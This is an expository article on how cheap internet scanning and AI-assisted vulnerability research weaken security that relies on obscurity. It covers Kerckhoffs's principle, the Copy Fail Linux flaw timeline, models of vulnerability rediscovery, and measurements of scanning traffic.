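# How cheap automated search is eroding defenses that rely on obscurity

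## What obscurity is and how a flaw becomes public

In computer security, obscurity is protection that lasts only until an attacker finds and understands something that a search would turn up. Unlisted servers and programs with private source code both have this protection. How long it lasts depends on how much time, money and skill it takes to find the hidden thing and see that it is open to attack. After 2013, scanning software made it much easier to find machines on the internet. More recently, AI agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop and choose their own next steps, have made it easier to understand what a scan finds.

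Specialists mostly use "security by obscurity" as a criticism. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, define it as the idea that hiding how a system works helps protect it from adversaries, and they do not dismiss the intuition. An attacker who does not know where something is or how it works is less likely to break into it, and a published flaw can show attackers how to get in. The case against hiding is that it turns away honest researchers who would have reported the flaw, and that owners who feel safe put off repairs. Park and Park add that the field has opposed hiding for decades based mostly on experience, with little written evidence.

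### Hidden designs and secret keys

The classic statement of that opposition is Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), which set out six requirements for a cipher that an army could use in the field. The famous one is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Another is that the correspondents must be able to memorize the key and change it whenever they like.

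Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to refer to the physical parts of the system, such as tables, code dictionaries and mechanical devices, and not to the key. So many people in an army would have to carry this material that any engagement might compromise it, even if all of them were loyal. He rejected the French army's code dictionary for that reason alone. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighboring countries could copy.

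In the broader modern version, which Petitcolas gives in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, the security of a cipher must lie only in the choice of its keys, and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. The rule does not require anyone to publish a design. A secret key is a random value that is too long to guess and that its owner can change if it leaks. A hidden design has neither property. When it leaks, the owner has to build a new one and replace every copy in use.

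Kerckhoffs also answered officers who argued that a cipher need only hold for three or four hours, because orders in the field don't matter for longer than that. He replied that some messages stay sensitive for much longer, such as those from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. Also, once the enemy has broken one message, he can immediately read every later message in the same key. Similarly, the first attacker to understand a program's hidden design may need months, but can then use that knowledge against every copy.

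Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the assumption part of a mathematical theory of ciphers. His work on ciphers goes back to a 1945 report, which the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie (2015) notes was confidential. The published version, *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), assumes that "the enemy knows the system being used", which cryptographers call Shannon's maxim.

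Shannon gave two reasons for assuming that the enemy knows the system, even though a codebreaker often does not. First, a codebreaker who is unsure which of three types of cipher produced a message can treat the type as part of the key and give each type a probability. The hidden design is then a very short key, with only three possibilities to try. A simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, has 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10^26. (Having many keys is necessary but not sufficient. Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of intercepted English are normally enough to identify the right key of such a cipher.) Second, the assumption is pessimistic and therefore safe, and in the long run it is realistic, since a designer "must expect his system to be found out eventually". Shannon's argument did not depend on how soon that happens, but anyone who relies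 on keeping something hidden needs to know how long it will stay hidden.

### What people hide

Outside cryptography, people rely on hiding at least four things. The simplest is a location. For example, a company puts a test server online without linking to it anywhere, and assumes that only staff who have the address will visit.

A maker hides a design when it ships a program without its source code, or a chip without documentation. Common examples are firewalls and the gateways that let staff reach an office network from home, whose makers keep the internal software closed. A commentary in Infosecurity Magazine argues that these devices were considered secure partly because outsiders found the code hard to analyze. But anyone can buy one and take it apart, so the design is hidden only from people who are unwilling or unable to do that work.

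People also hide flaws they already know about, and *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (Kaufman, 2026) describes two customs for doing so. In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes it after an agreed or fixed time, often 90 days. Until then, those who know about the flaw keep an embargo, which is a promise of silence. The other custom, which Kaufman calls "bugs are bugs", is especially common among Linux developers. They fix the flaw in public as fast as they can without drawing attention to it, hoping nobody will notice one security fix among so many ordinary changes. Slides on the kernel security team, hosted by the Linux Foundation (2023), include a rule against announcements of any kind. They also reproduce a 2008 exchange in which a critic complained that Linux release notes never used the word "security" when describing fixes for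 security bugs. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, answered that "they are just normal bugs".

Finally, a defender can hide the fact that something exists at all. A bank may have an internal tool unknown to outsiders, and an AI company may use an unannounced model. Shannon's examples of this kind of secrecy were invisible ink and messages concealed inside innocent text, and he left it out of his theory as "primarily a psychological problem". Hiding something's existence works as long as nobody thinks to look, but one careless mention can prompt a search.

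### The life of one flaw

A well-documented flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs a large share of the world's servers, went through every stage. It entered the code in 2017 as part of an optimization. According to CERT-EU's *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel ("Copy Fail")* (2026), an advisory from the computer emergency team of the EU institutions, it affected every mainstream Linux distribution with a kernel built since then. It let an ordinary user of a machine take full control of it. The flaw was obscure even though the kernel's source code is open, because for more than eight years either no one who read the code noticed it or no one who noticed it spoke up.

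Taeyang Lee of the security firm Theori reported the flaw privately to the Linux kernel's security team on March 23, 2026, according to Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026). Theori had found it partly with its own AI-assisted scanning tool. Such reports stay confidential while developers work on a fix. Once a fix is ready, the reporter or an affected party can ask the team to withhold it for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*.

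The fix went into the main version of the kernel on April 1, nine days after the report. Anyone could read the change from then on, but not every reader would grasp its importance. On April 22 the flaw received a CVE, the public identifier and record that vulnerabilities get, but it still attracted little notice. According to a message in the mailing-list archive of Openwall (2026), a Linux security project, kernel developers scored 168 CVEs for severity on April 25 alone. This one got 7.8 out of 10 and the rest ranged from 7.1 to 9.8, so a company deciding what to repair first had no reason to pick it out from the others.

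The flaw was publicly disclosed on April 29 under the name Copy Fail. UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), a notice to the university's staff, records that working attack code appeared within 24 hours and that real attacks had been reported by April 30. On May 1 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, or KEVs, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerability Affecting Linux* (2026). A CISA listing legally obliges federal civilian agencies to repair the flaw by a set date, in this case May 15 according to CyberInsider (2026).

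Many users could not have installed a fix on the day of disclosure. Few people take the kernel straight from its developers. Most wait for a distribution such as Ubuntu or Red Hat to package it, and on April 30 CERT-EU knew of no distribution that had shipped a fixed package. The time between the release of a fix and its installation by users is called the patch gap. For Copy Fail, it began on April 1 and ended for each machine when the fix was installed. The gap is dangerous because an attacker can compare the old code with the new and work back to the flaw. The nonprofit ISRG (Internet Security Research Group) warns that this applies to closed source code too. It advises developers to look for similar flaws before they ship a fix, since attackers will do so right afterward.

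A flaw is called a zero-day if attackers use it before its public disclosure, and an n-day if they use it afterward. The attacks that UCLA reported on Copy Fail were n-day attacks. If someone had read the fix and attacked on April 15, Copy Fail would have counted as a zero-day, even though the fix had been public for two weeks.

The figures researchers use to measure such events shift in the same way. Time to exploit is the number of days from a flaw's disclosure, or from its patch, to the first known attack, and it is negative if the attack came first. Taking April 30 as the date of the first known attack, Copy Fail's time to exploit was one day from disclosure but 29 days from the fix. The exposure window is defined more loosely, as the time between a weakness becoming reachable or known and the first attack on it. For Copy Fail it was 38 days if the count starts with Lee's report, and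 more than eight years if it starts when the flaw entered the code. All these figures are correct, so comparing two studies requires knowing which starting date each used. Every figure would also be lower if an earlier attack had gone undetected.

### Scanning addresses and understanding code

An attacker looking for a hidden machine can use ordinary software to try one address after another and note which ones answer. IPv4, the older and still widely used system of internet addresses, has 2^32 addresses, or about 4.3 billion, all of which a program can try quickly. A 128-bit secret key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, too many for any program to try them all.

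A scan shows that a machine exists and often what software it runs, but not whether that software has an unpublished flaw. Finding one requires reading the code or studying how the program behaves, and until recently this took skilled people, who were always scarce. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, a 2026 essay from the blog of the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, argues that their scarcity was itself a defense. The best researchers took the trouble to learn how web browsers work internally because a reliable attack on a browser brings money and status. They rarely bothered with routers, printers or the systems of a regional hospital, even though these were often weaker, and the people who ran those systems had come to rely on being overlooked.

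The essay forecasts that AI agents will end it. An agent does not get bored, has already been trained on the published literature on kinds of flaw, and can test whether an attack works. This is one experienced practitioner's view, but none of the veteran researchers the author consulted disputed the direction, only how far it would go. One expected layered defenses to keep attacks difficult even after flaws become easy to find. Another pointed out that many of the most advanced techniques were never written down, so a model may not be able to reproduce them.

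Reverse engineering, or figuring out how a program functions from the finished product, is an earlier example of skilled work becoming common. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes how it was slow manual labor until software tools opened it to many more people. Those tools had already made closed source code less effective at hiding flaws. In April 2026, Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* listed how much further AI would weaken that protection as the first unknown, though it predicted that AI would soon find flaws in commercial products without the source code. Opinion on open code has changed faster. An article on Lawfare, online by the end of 2025, saw many obstacles to language models matching even an average person at finding bugs by reading code, but a few months later Theori's tool helped find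 Copy Fail.

According to the Linux kernel documentation, researchers should report a flaw privately unless it is already public or trivial to discover, for instance because anyone could find it again with a widely available scanning tool. If agents make most flaws that easy to find, embargoes and quiet fixes will do little to keep them secret. But defenders can run the same agents and may find a flaw first, and an attacker who understands a flaw still has to turn it into a working attack that is worth the effort. It is therefore unclear whether making flaws easier to understand shortens the exposure window, and if so by how much.

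## How much protection hiding gives in theory

### Searching for an address

The maximum time an attacker needs to find a target by trying every possible location is the number of locations divided by the number of tries per second. Both numbers are easy to get for machines on the internet. *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) gives the top speed of ZMap, a free scanner released in 2013, as 1.488 million probes a second on a one-gigabit line. Each probe tests whether one machine accepts connections on one port, one of the 65,536 numbered channels that programs use to offer services.

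At that speed, scanning one port on all 2^32 IPv4 addresses takes about 48 minutes. Scanning every port on every address means trying 2^48 combinations, which takes about six years. In IPv6, the newer address system, a single subnet, the block that one office might use, normally has 2^64 addresses. Checking one port on each of them would take about 390,000 years.

The work is easy to divide, so a thousand such lines would cut the six years to a little over two days. They would still need about 390 years for the IPv6 subnet.

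Moving a service to an unusual port delays attackers somewhat, and many services already sit on one. According to measurements that Durumeric and colleagues cite, only 3% of web services that use HTTP and 6% of services that use the encryption protocol TLS run on the standard ports, 80 and 443. ZMap's developers responded by letting the program scan many ports in one run. When a scanner gets a reply, it often comes from equipment in between that answers on a machine's behalf, so the attacker needs a slower second step to learn what is really there.

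These calculations are for an attacker who has no idea where to start. Most attackers have some idea, so the protection depends on how many places are worth trying given what they already know. If an administrator numbers the machines in an IPv6 subnet from 1 upward, an attacker who guesses that habit will try the low numbers first, and at ZMap's speed the first 65,536 addresses take less than a tenth of a second. Public records can make even that search unnecessary. When a company obtains a certificate, the file that lets a browser check a website's identity, the issuer normally enters the site's name in a public log, and an attacker can then find the address with an ordinary lookup.

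Knowing the owner's habits doesn't narrow the search for a random key, because every value is equally likely. At 1.488 million tries a second, trying every value of a 128-bit key would take about 7 × 10^24 years. An IPv6 address chosen at random would be about as hard to guess as a 64-bit key. But every machine that connects to the address must have it, the address appears in traffic records along the way, and people rarely handle addresses as carefully as keys.

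### How long a flaw stays private

No one can list every possible flaw, so the usual model treats discovery as random. If other people find a given flaw at a constant rate r per day, the probability that it is still private after T days is exp(−rT). This model is memoryless, meaning that a flaw that has stayed private for five years is as likely to be found by someone else tomorrow as one first found this morning.

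The best-known figure for r comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The study used records of 207 exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack, from a private group that the researchers code-named BUSBY. The records covered 2002 to 2016. According to Ablon's slides for the study, the researchers divided the period into intervals, such as years. At the end of each interval, they counted the stockpiled flaws that outsiders had found and published, removed them, and continued with the rest and any new finds. The median share found and published over all the yearly intervals was 5.76%, usually quoted as 5.7%.

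The median yearly chance of rediscovery, 5.7%, corresponds to a rate of about 0.00016 per day, which gives a 1.4% chance within 90 days under the model. Ablon and Bogart also measured 90-day intervals directly and found a median of 0.87%. Both medians are shaky because the standard deviations (6.8 and 5.3 percentage points) are larger than the medians.

In the same study, Ablon and Bogart estimated that a flaw stays private for 6.9 years on average, using a model that also assumes a constant rate. This implies a 13.5% chance that a flaw becomes public within a year and a 3.5% chance within 90 days, more than double the stockpile figure. Part of the gap is probably because the two estimates used different sets of flaws. The lifetime estimate used only the 127 whose discovery date and current status were known, while the stockpile also included flaws of uncertain status and flaws that had disappeared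 when programmers rewrote the code. The difference hardly matters for a 90-day embargo, because all the estimates put the risk below 4%.

The table also includes a much higher rate, assumed rather than measured, at which outsiders would rediscover half of all flaws within 90 days.

| Assumption about r | Found again in 7 days | In 30 days | In 90 days | In a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 5.7% |
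| Average private life of 6.9 years | 0.3% | 1.2% | 3.5% | 13.5% |
| Half within 90 days | 5% | 21% | 50% | 94% |

At the highest rate, a 90-day embargo carries about a 50% risk, while the seven days that Linux kernel developers may withhold a finished fix carry only a 5% risk. That rate is about 48 times the one implied by the 5.7% figure. If r grows in proportion to the number of equally able searchers, reaching it would take 48 times as many searchers, which would be a large increase for people but may not be for AI agents.

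Agents may also overlap more than people do in the flaws they find. Ablon and Bogart point out that researchers can often rediscover even deeply buried flaws if they all hunt with the same techniques. They were writing about people, but thousands of agents running on the same few models would be an extreme case.

A more basic problem with the 5.7% is that it counts a flaw as found only when someone made it public. Ablon lists this among the study's caveats, noting that the researchers compared one private collection with public knowledge, when ideally they would have compared several private collections. If an intelligence service found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept it secret, the data would not show it. Counting such secret rediscoveries could only raise the rate, by an unknown amount.

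Governments have used such figures to decide what to keep secret. In the United States, agencies jointly decide through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process whether to tell a product's maker about a flaw or keep it for spying. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose any flaw in the National Security Agency's stockpile.

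### Other estimates, and why they differ

Estimates from before 2017 of how often different people find the same flaw were mostly below 10%. The earliest that *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) discusses is Andy Ozment's from 2005. He searched Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 for flaws that the company credited to more than one finder, and these averaged just under 8%. Ablon and Bogart list several more estimates. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) found an overlap of 2.25% to 5% among flaws reported to programs that pay for them. Moussouris and Siegel (2015) used a model to estimate 9% for software that nobody had tested for security and 0.08% for more secure software.

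Herr and colleagues used the bug records of Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and counted a rediscovery whenever two different parties had reported the same flaw. In the first version of their paper, from July 2017, they reported that independent parties found 15% to 20% of flaws at least twice within a year, in a dataset of more than 4,300 flaws. This rate was much higher than earlier work had reported.

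Critics who checked the published data soon found problems in the Chrome figures. In Lawfare's *What You See Is What You Get*, the researchers acknowledged two mistakes and gave a new range of 10% to 15% for the rediscovery rate. They had trusted the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's bug database, but Google's automatic testing system had generated many of those duplicates, and others were repeat reports by the same person. After checking the records by hand, Herr and colleagues published a revision in October 2017 with about 2,600 flaws and an overall rediscovery rate of 12.7%. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. They also dropped a thought experiment from the July version, which had suggested that rediscovery of flaws held by American intelligence agencies might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year.

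The 12.7% and RAND's 5.7% are compatible because they describe different flaws and different events. Chrome and Android attract many researchers hoping for a reward, and a flaw that one of them can find is likely to be one that another can find too. BUSBY's flaws were ones that a specialist group had found and considered worth turning into weapons. RAND's figure is a yearly rate, while the 12.7% is the share of reported flaws that had a second finder at any point in the records. Neither figure measures how often criminals find a flaw that a friendly researcher has already reported.

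The bug records cast doubt on the constant rate. For Chrome and Android, Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure. Multiplied by the overall rediscovery rates, that means more than 6% of Chrome's flaws and 13% of Android's had a second finder within a month, compared with 0.5% at RAND's yearly rate. Some of this clustering may only reflect repairs, since people stop reporting a flaw once the maker has fixed it. But some is probably real, because a new tool or line of research can send several people to the same code at once. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL went unnoticed for a little over two years, and then a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it within days of each other.

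If discoveries cluster like this, the average rate understates the risk during an embargo. People often find a flaw because something has made it easier to find, and others have access to the same thing. The risk that someone else will find the flaw is then highest in the first weeks, which are the weeks an embargo has to cover.

### Who finds the flaw first

The model so far treats all finders alike, but a second finder who reports the flaw does no harm. The danger is an attacker who finds it before the maker has a fix. People have long disputed whether hiding the code makes that more likely, and the most elegant answer is that hiding makes no difference.

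Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that hiding source code slows testers and attackers by the same factor, which leaves the attacker's chances unchanged. He started from a statistical pattern in large programs, where after t hours of testing, further flaws turn up at a rate of roughly K/t per hour, with K a constant. Suppose that publishing the code makes everyone λ times faster at finding flaws. In t hours, testers now do the equivalent of λt hours of work, so an attacker working at the old speed would find flaws at a rate of K/(λt). But the attacker also works λ times faster, so the rate is λ × K/(λt), which is K/t again.

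The cancellation holds only if the program has many flaws that vary in how hard they are to find, testers fix the flaws they find, and λ is the same for attackers and defenders. Anderson meant it as a baseline to help people look for cases where the symmetry does not hold.

Ablon and Bogart's RAND study estimated that flaws stayed private for an average of 6.5 years in open-source code and 6.9 years in closed code. That gap is well within chance, so the data are compatible with no real difference between the two. But the study covered so few flaws that the uncertainty on each estimate runs from about four and a half or five years to more than nine, so it could have missed a fairly large difference.

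AI agents weaken the assumption about fixing the most. Park and Park note that people still have to sort through automated findings, check the difficult cases and ship stable repairs, and that backlogs of unrepaired flaws are growing. If agents find flaws much faster but repairs don't speed up, attackers get the full benefit of λ and defenders get only part of it. This would hurt both open and closed programs.

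Park and Park break the symmetry at a different point, by modeling who chooses to look. In their model, hackers choose between an open system, which costs nothing to examine, and a closed one, which costs k. Good hackers report the flaws they find, while bad ones exploit them. A hacker's chance of being first to find a flaw depends on skill and on how many others picked the same system. The model assumes that both kinds of hacker are equally skilled and differ only in that bad hackers tend to gain more from a flaw, because rewards for reporting are usually much smaller than the profits of extortion.

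The simplest version has two hackers. Say a find is worth 10 to a bad hacker and 2 to a good one, and examining the closed system costs 1. The closed system is less crowded, so a hacker has a better chance of being first there. The bad hacker will examine it if that chance is better by more than 10 percentage points (1/10), while the good hacker needs more than 50 (1/2). If the improvement is between those two values, the cost deters the good hacker, who would have reported the flaw, but not the bad one.

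Park and Park prove that the same thing happens with many hackers and many systems. If anyone finds a flaw in a closed system, the first to do so is more likely to be a bad hacker than in an open system. The stronger claim, that a closed system is more likely overall to fall to a bad hacker, also requires that very high rewards be more common among bad hackers than good ones, and that there be enough hackers in total. If there are few, a closed system may stay safe because nobody tries to break into it.

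How many hackers are enough depends on the assumptions. Park and Park calculated bounds for one open and one closed system under 54 combinations of assumptions, with a fifth of the hackers being bad in each. Fewer than 100 hackers were enough in 48 of the combinations. The bound was 4,303 in the least favorable one, where good and bad hackers have nearly the same motives and the closed system is hard to examine.

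This condition ties the theory more closely to the cost of search than the slogan against obscurity does. Hiding may protect a hospital's homemade scheduling program simply because no serious hacker has looked at it in ten years. As searching gets cheaper, the number of potential finders grows and the theorem begins to apply to the program. Park and Park expect AI to increase the number of hackers in this way. They add that good hackers may get discouraged if the flaws they report aren't fixed, and that AI may let bad hackers profit more from the flaws they find. Either change would strengthen their result.

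They do not discuss an effect in the other direction. If agents make closed code nearly as easy to examine as open code, k shrinks, and so does the range in which only bad hackers find the closed system worth examining. Open and closed systems would then attract similar people, which brings back something like Anderson's tie. But k also includes the risk that a company will sue an honest researcher, which better tools don't remove.

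The proof assumes that at least some good hackers can examine open systems at no cost. If everyone faces even a small cost, the result for very large numbers of hackers may fail, although Park and Park expect it to hold for realistic numbers. The model also ends when a flaw is discovered, so it doesn't cover how quickly makers repair the flaws that good hackers report.

### When concealment favors the defender

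In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire tried to reconcile the accepted military practice of hiding positions with the computer experts' slogan that there is "no security through obscurity." In his model, disclosure helps both attackers and defenders. Secrecy makes sense when disclosure would help attackers a lot and defenders only a little, as with the route of a troop ship. Publication makes sense in the opposite case, which is how supporters of open-source software see their own work.

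Swire explains that computers differ from troop ships mainly because they can be attacked repeatedly. Hiding works best against a first attack. After that, its value depends on how many attacks follow, how much attackers learn from each one, whether they tell each other, and whether the defender can change the defense between attacks. A covered pit on the road to a fort may stop the first raiding party, but a second party that has heard about it will get past unless the defenders have dug a new pit somewhere else.

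Nearly all of these factors make hiding less effective for software. An attacker can try thousands of times at almost no cost, on a private copy if necessary, and can share a working method in seconds. Suppose each attempt has a one in ten chance of uncovering the hidden feature. The chance that it stays hidden is 90% after one attempt, 35% after ten, and about 0.5% after fifty. AI agents make attempts even cheaper. The only factor in Swire's list that could offset this is the defender's ability to change the defense, but a shipped design, unlike a key, is hard to change.

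Swire's model sorts cases well, but it doesn't measure how much publishing a flaw would help attackers or defenders. People who disagree about whether to publish usually disagree about this too, and the model gives them no way to settle it.

Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, makes a bolder case for hiding. He argues that defenders should hide their habits and study those of their attackers, as poker players do. Under Kerckhoffs's rule, security is like a poker game in which everyone knows how the opponents play and only the cards are hidden, but real players also hide how they play.

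Pavlovic's main idea is that an attack may be easy to run but very hard to invent. Cryptographers measure how hard an attack is to run by the number of steps a computer needs, and they tacitly assume that if a fast attack exists, someone will find it. Pavlovic calls the difficulty of inventing an attack "logical complexity" and defines it, roughly, as the time needed to get from a description of the system to the attack, using one of the shortest programs that can do so. A system is logically secure if that time is long for every possible attack. He concedes that hiding the code mostly fails because reverse engineering is effective, so he assumes that the attacker can read everything.

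As an example, Pavlovic imagines a system that anyone could break, but only by a method that would also yield a proof that P ≠ NP. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe it, so the attack very likely exists, but nobody knows how to construct it. Pavlovic jokes that such a system could safely guard a $1 million bank account, since a thief would leave behind a proof worth a $1 million prize.

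Pavlovic makes a good case that obscurity can be strong, but a weaker one for relying on it. By his account, logical complexity depends on what the attacker already knows about programming, so it falls whenever that knowledge grows. Defenders can estimate how long a computer would take to try every key, but they have no comparable way to estimate how long someone will take to think of an attack. Once one person works out an attack and publishes it, others can easily run it, so everyone loses the protection at once. AI that reasons well about code reduces the kind of difficulty that Pavlovic wanted to build on. He presented the theory as a sketch and left the design of systems based on it to future work.

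### Delay, deterrence and noise

Hiding can still give a defender more time, fewer casual attackers, and attacks that are easier to detect. The first two depend directly on how much effort searching takes.

Hiding a weakness delays attackers, but the delay helps only if the owner uses it to fix the weakness. A 90-day embargo that holds gives a manufacturer valuable time to repair a flaw, but a company that leaves an unpatched test server online gains nothing from the weeks before someone finds it. The length of the delay follows from the arithmetic above. Halving the cost of a search lets an attacker with a fixed budget search twice as many places, and doubling the rate of rediscovery roughly doubles the risk during a short embargo.

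Hiding deters casual attackers by making an attack cost more than it is likely to return. If finding a way into a hidden system costs $10,000 in labor and succeeds one time in ten, an attack is worthwhile only when the target is worth more than $100,000 to the attacker. If the cost falls to $100 and the odds stay the same, the threshold falls to $1,000. Pavlovic gives two everyday examples of this sort of protection. A childproof lock has no key and keeps out only those who can't work out the mechanism. Movie studios encrypted DVDs, but every disc had to carry its own key or it wouldn't play, so the scheme relied on most buyers not knowing where to look. It stopped most of them until someone reverse engineered it and others could use the resulting software. An AI agent can do that reverse engineering for a buyer with no skill.

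Cheap automated search doesn't necessarily reduce the noise an intruder makes. An intruder who doesn't know the layout of a network has to try things, and the defender can record each wrong guess. Pavlovic models this as a small game. While attackers are outside, they need only one weak point, and the defender has to guard them all. Once inside, they have to hide every sign of their presence, because the defender can catch them from just one. The defender in the game does best by giving up a little ground as bait and watching who takes it. Pavlovic admits that his attacker is unrealistically simple and takes every bait.

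This advantage exists only where the search happens on the defender's own machines. Someone who finds a server through a public log, or takes apart a purchased firewall at home, triggers no alarm. A bank that hides decoy accounts inside its network may therefore get more warnings as guessing becomes easier, though they help only if somebody reads them. The maker of a closed device gets no warning until the first attack on a customer.

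## What measurements of internet scanning show

How long a machine stays hidden depends on how many people are scanning and how fast their scanners are. Researchers measure scanning with network telescopes, which are blocks of internet addresses that no machine uses. Nobody has a reason to contact these addresses, so any traffic they receive is a scan, a mistake, or a stray reply from the victim of an attack that used a forged return address.

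A year after ZMap's release in 2013, its developers looked for it in network telescope data and found that its few users mostly studied protocols of academic interest. Durumeric and colleagues report that by the first quarter of 2024, ZMap was sending 35.4% of the packets in internet-wide scans over TCP, the protocol that most online services use. Its use grew much faster after 2020.

The 2024 figure comes from ORION, a telescope of about 500,000 addresses that Merit Network runs in Michigan. Durumeric and colleagues counted traffic as a scan if its source tried at least ten of these addresses. They credited a scan to ZMap if its packets carried a fixed number that ZMap writes into them. Anyone can remove the number from their own copy of ZMap, so the true share is probably higher. Durumeric and colleagues also cite a study by Griffioen and colleagues, which counted scans instead of packets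 and put ZMap's share in 2024 at 59%.

Longer records have large gaps. Ismail, Hammad and colleagues (2025), in *Merit Network Telescope*, examined nearly 20 years of traffic from ORION and its larger predecessor. The number of traffic spikes per year doubled from 2020. Packet counts also grew faster than data volume, which suggests more scanning, because probes are small. But Merit cut the telescope's size by 60% in 2018, and 28,549 hourly files, about one in six, are missing. More than half of the missing hours fall between 2011 and 2014, so the archive can't clearly show what ZMap's release changed.

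### Who is scanning

Academics wrote ZMap but send little of its traffic. According to Durumeric and colleagues, none of the 100 networks that send the most ZMap traffic belongs to a university. Most of the traffic comes from security companies and from cloud providers that rent machines to them and others. Google's cloud is by far the largest source, and its main ZMap user is Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells businesses an up-to-date list of their own machines on the internet. Other firms scan to rate how well companies look after their systems, and some governments use scan data to warn the owners of vulnerable systems.

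Criminals also scan the internet. Variants of Mirai and Medusa, two botnets (networks of hijacked devices), adopted ZMap between 2021 and 2023. The criminal share of all scanning is hard to estimate because a probe from a rented cloud machine looks much the same whoever rents it. *Aggressive Internet-Wide Scanners* (2023), which covers 22 months of ORION data, separates scanners that publicly state their purpose from those that never do. This division is useful, but a scanner that doesn't state its purpose isn't necessarily criminal.

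Scanners that don't attack machines also make them harder to hide. Companies such as Shodan scan the internet constantly and let people search the results, so an attacker can look up a machine without sending any probes.

The newest figures suggest that ordinary network telescopes miss much of the scanning aimed at the cloud networks where businesses keep their servers. For *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation*, Kempen, Mok and colleagues (2026) rented 336 machines from five cloud companies for 18 days in April 2025 and configured them not to reply to incoming traffic. They compared the traffic these machines received with the traffic at two ordinary telescopes, one in the United States with more than 10 million addresses and one in the Netherlands with 65,536.

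The researchers had to adjust their definition of a scanner for each telescope, because a small telescope receives few of a scanner's probes. A scanner that sends 100,000 packets a second to random addresses would hit the American telescope about 226,000 times in 15 minutes, but the cloud machines only seven times.

Kempen and colleagues identified 941,000 scanners, only 0.6% of which reached all three places. Almost 6,900 reached only the cloud machines, and these mostly tried ports for encrypted websites, administration pages and email. Scanners that reached only one of the ordinary telescopes most often tried Telnet, an old remote-login service that botnets often attack. Scanners can also avoid the best-known telescopes, because those telescopes' address ranges are public. Measurements based only on unused addresses are therefore likely to underestimate how much scanning a company's cloud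 server receives.

### How soon a scanner arrives

The cloud data show only indirectly how long a machine that has just gone online, with nothing pointing to it, waits for its first contact. The 336 machines received 5.7 million packets a day, or one every five seconds for each machine. In an average hour, about 15,500 different sources contacted them. That is 46 per machine, and because many sources contacted several machines, the average machine must have been contacted by at least that many. If these contacts came at even intervals, a new machine would wait less than a minute and a half for the first one.

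This estimate is rough. Some of the traffic was meant for customers who had used the addresses before, and the daily volume fell by about a fifth during the study. Many visitors also try only a few ports, so the first visitor may miss the port the owner is using.

Researchers have better data on how soon people start scanning for a newly disclosed flaw. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to keep logs, and it let outsiders run their own code on a vulnerable server. Apache, the foundation that maintains Log4j, disclosed the flaw on December 10, 2021. *The Race to the Vulnerable* (2022) uses data from telescopes that Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues were already running on four blocks of 256 addresses, one in the United States and three in Europe. The telescopes accepted connections, so the researchers could read what a scanner sent next and tell whether it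 was looking for Log4Shell.

The first such probe reached the American block at about 11 p.m. UTC on December 9, from a source that a threat-intelligence company had classified as malicious. The first in Europe came 16 hours later, from a security company. Scanning peaked about a week after disclosure. Over two months the telescopes recorded 2,023 sources, but a few of them sent most of the traffic. On December 19 and 20, one Russian address sent about 80% of the more than 40,000 packets that reached the American block each day.

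The telescope's location made a large difference, with three quarters of the sources reaching only the American block. None of the four blocks picked up the earliest attacks. Hiesgen and colleagues note that the internet company Cloudflare saw an attempt on December 1, nine days before disclosure, and the network company Cisco saw one a day later. Telescopes show well when mass scanning begins, but they can easily miss a few early attackers who have chosen their targets.

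By January only malicious and unidentified sources were still looking for Log4Shell. In *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope*, Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2026) tracked attempts to exploit the flaw until October 2025, using 209 addresses in India. The attempts continued throughout, so the owner of an old server can't assume that attackers will lose interest in it. Increasingly, the attempts came from a small group of returning scanners that disguised their probes better than before. Singh and colleagues cite an estimate that about 125,000 servers were still potentially vulnerable in December 2023.

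### Names in public certificate logs

A new website usually appears in public certificate logs, even if its owner never meant to publicize it, because major browsers now require sites to be listed there. Google started the logs in 2013, two years after intruders at a Dutch certificate issuer obtained a false certificate for Google. The logs let companies spot certificates that someone else has obtained in their name.

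*The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem*, a 2018 study, tested whether anyone was using Certificate Transparency logs to find targets. Its researchers created 11 random names over 18 days and revealed them only through the logs. The sites received their first web requests between 59 minutes and 19 days after their names were logged.

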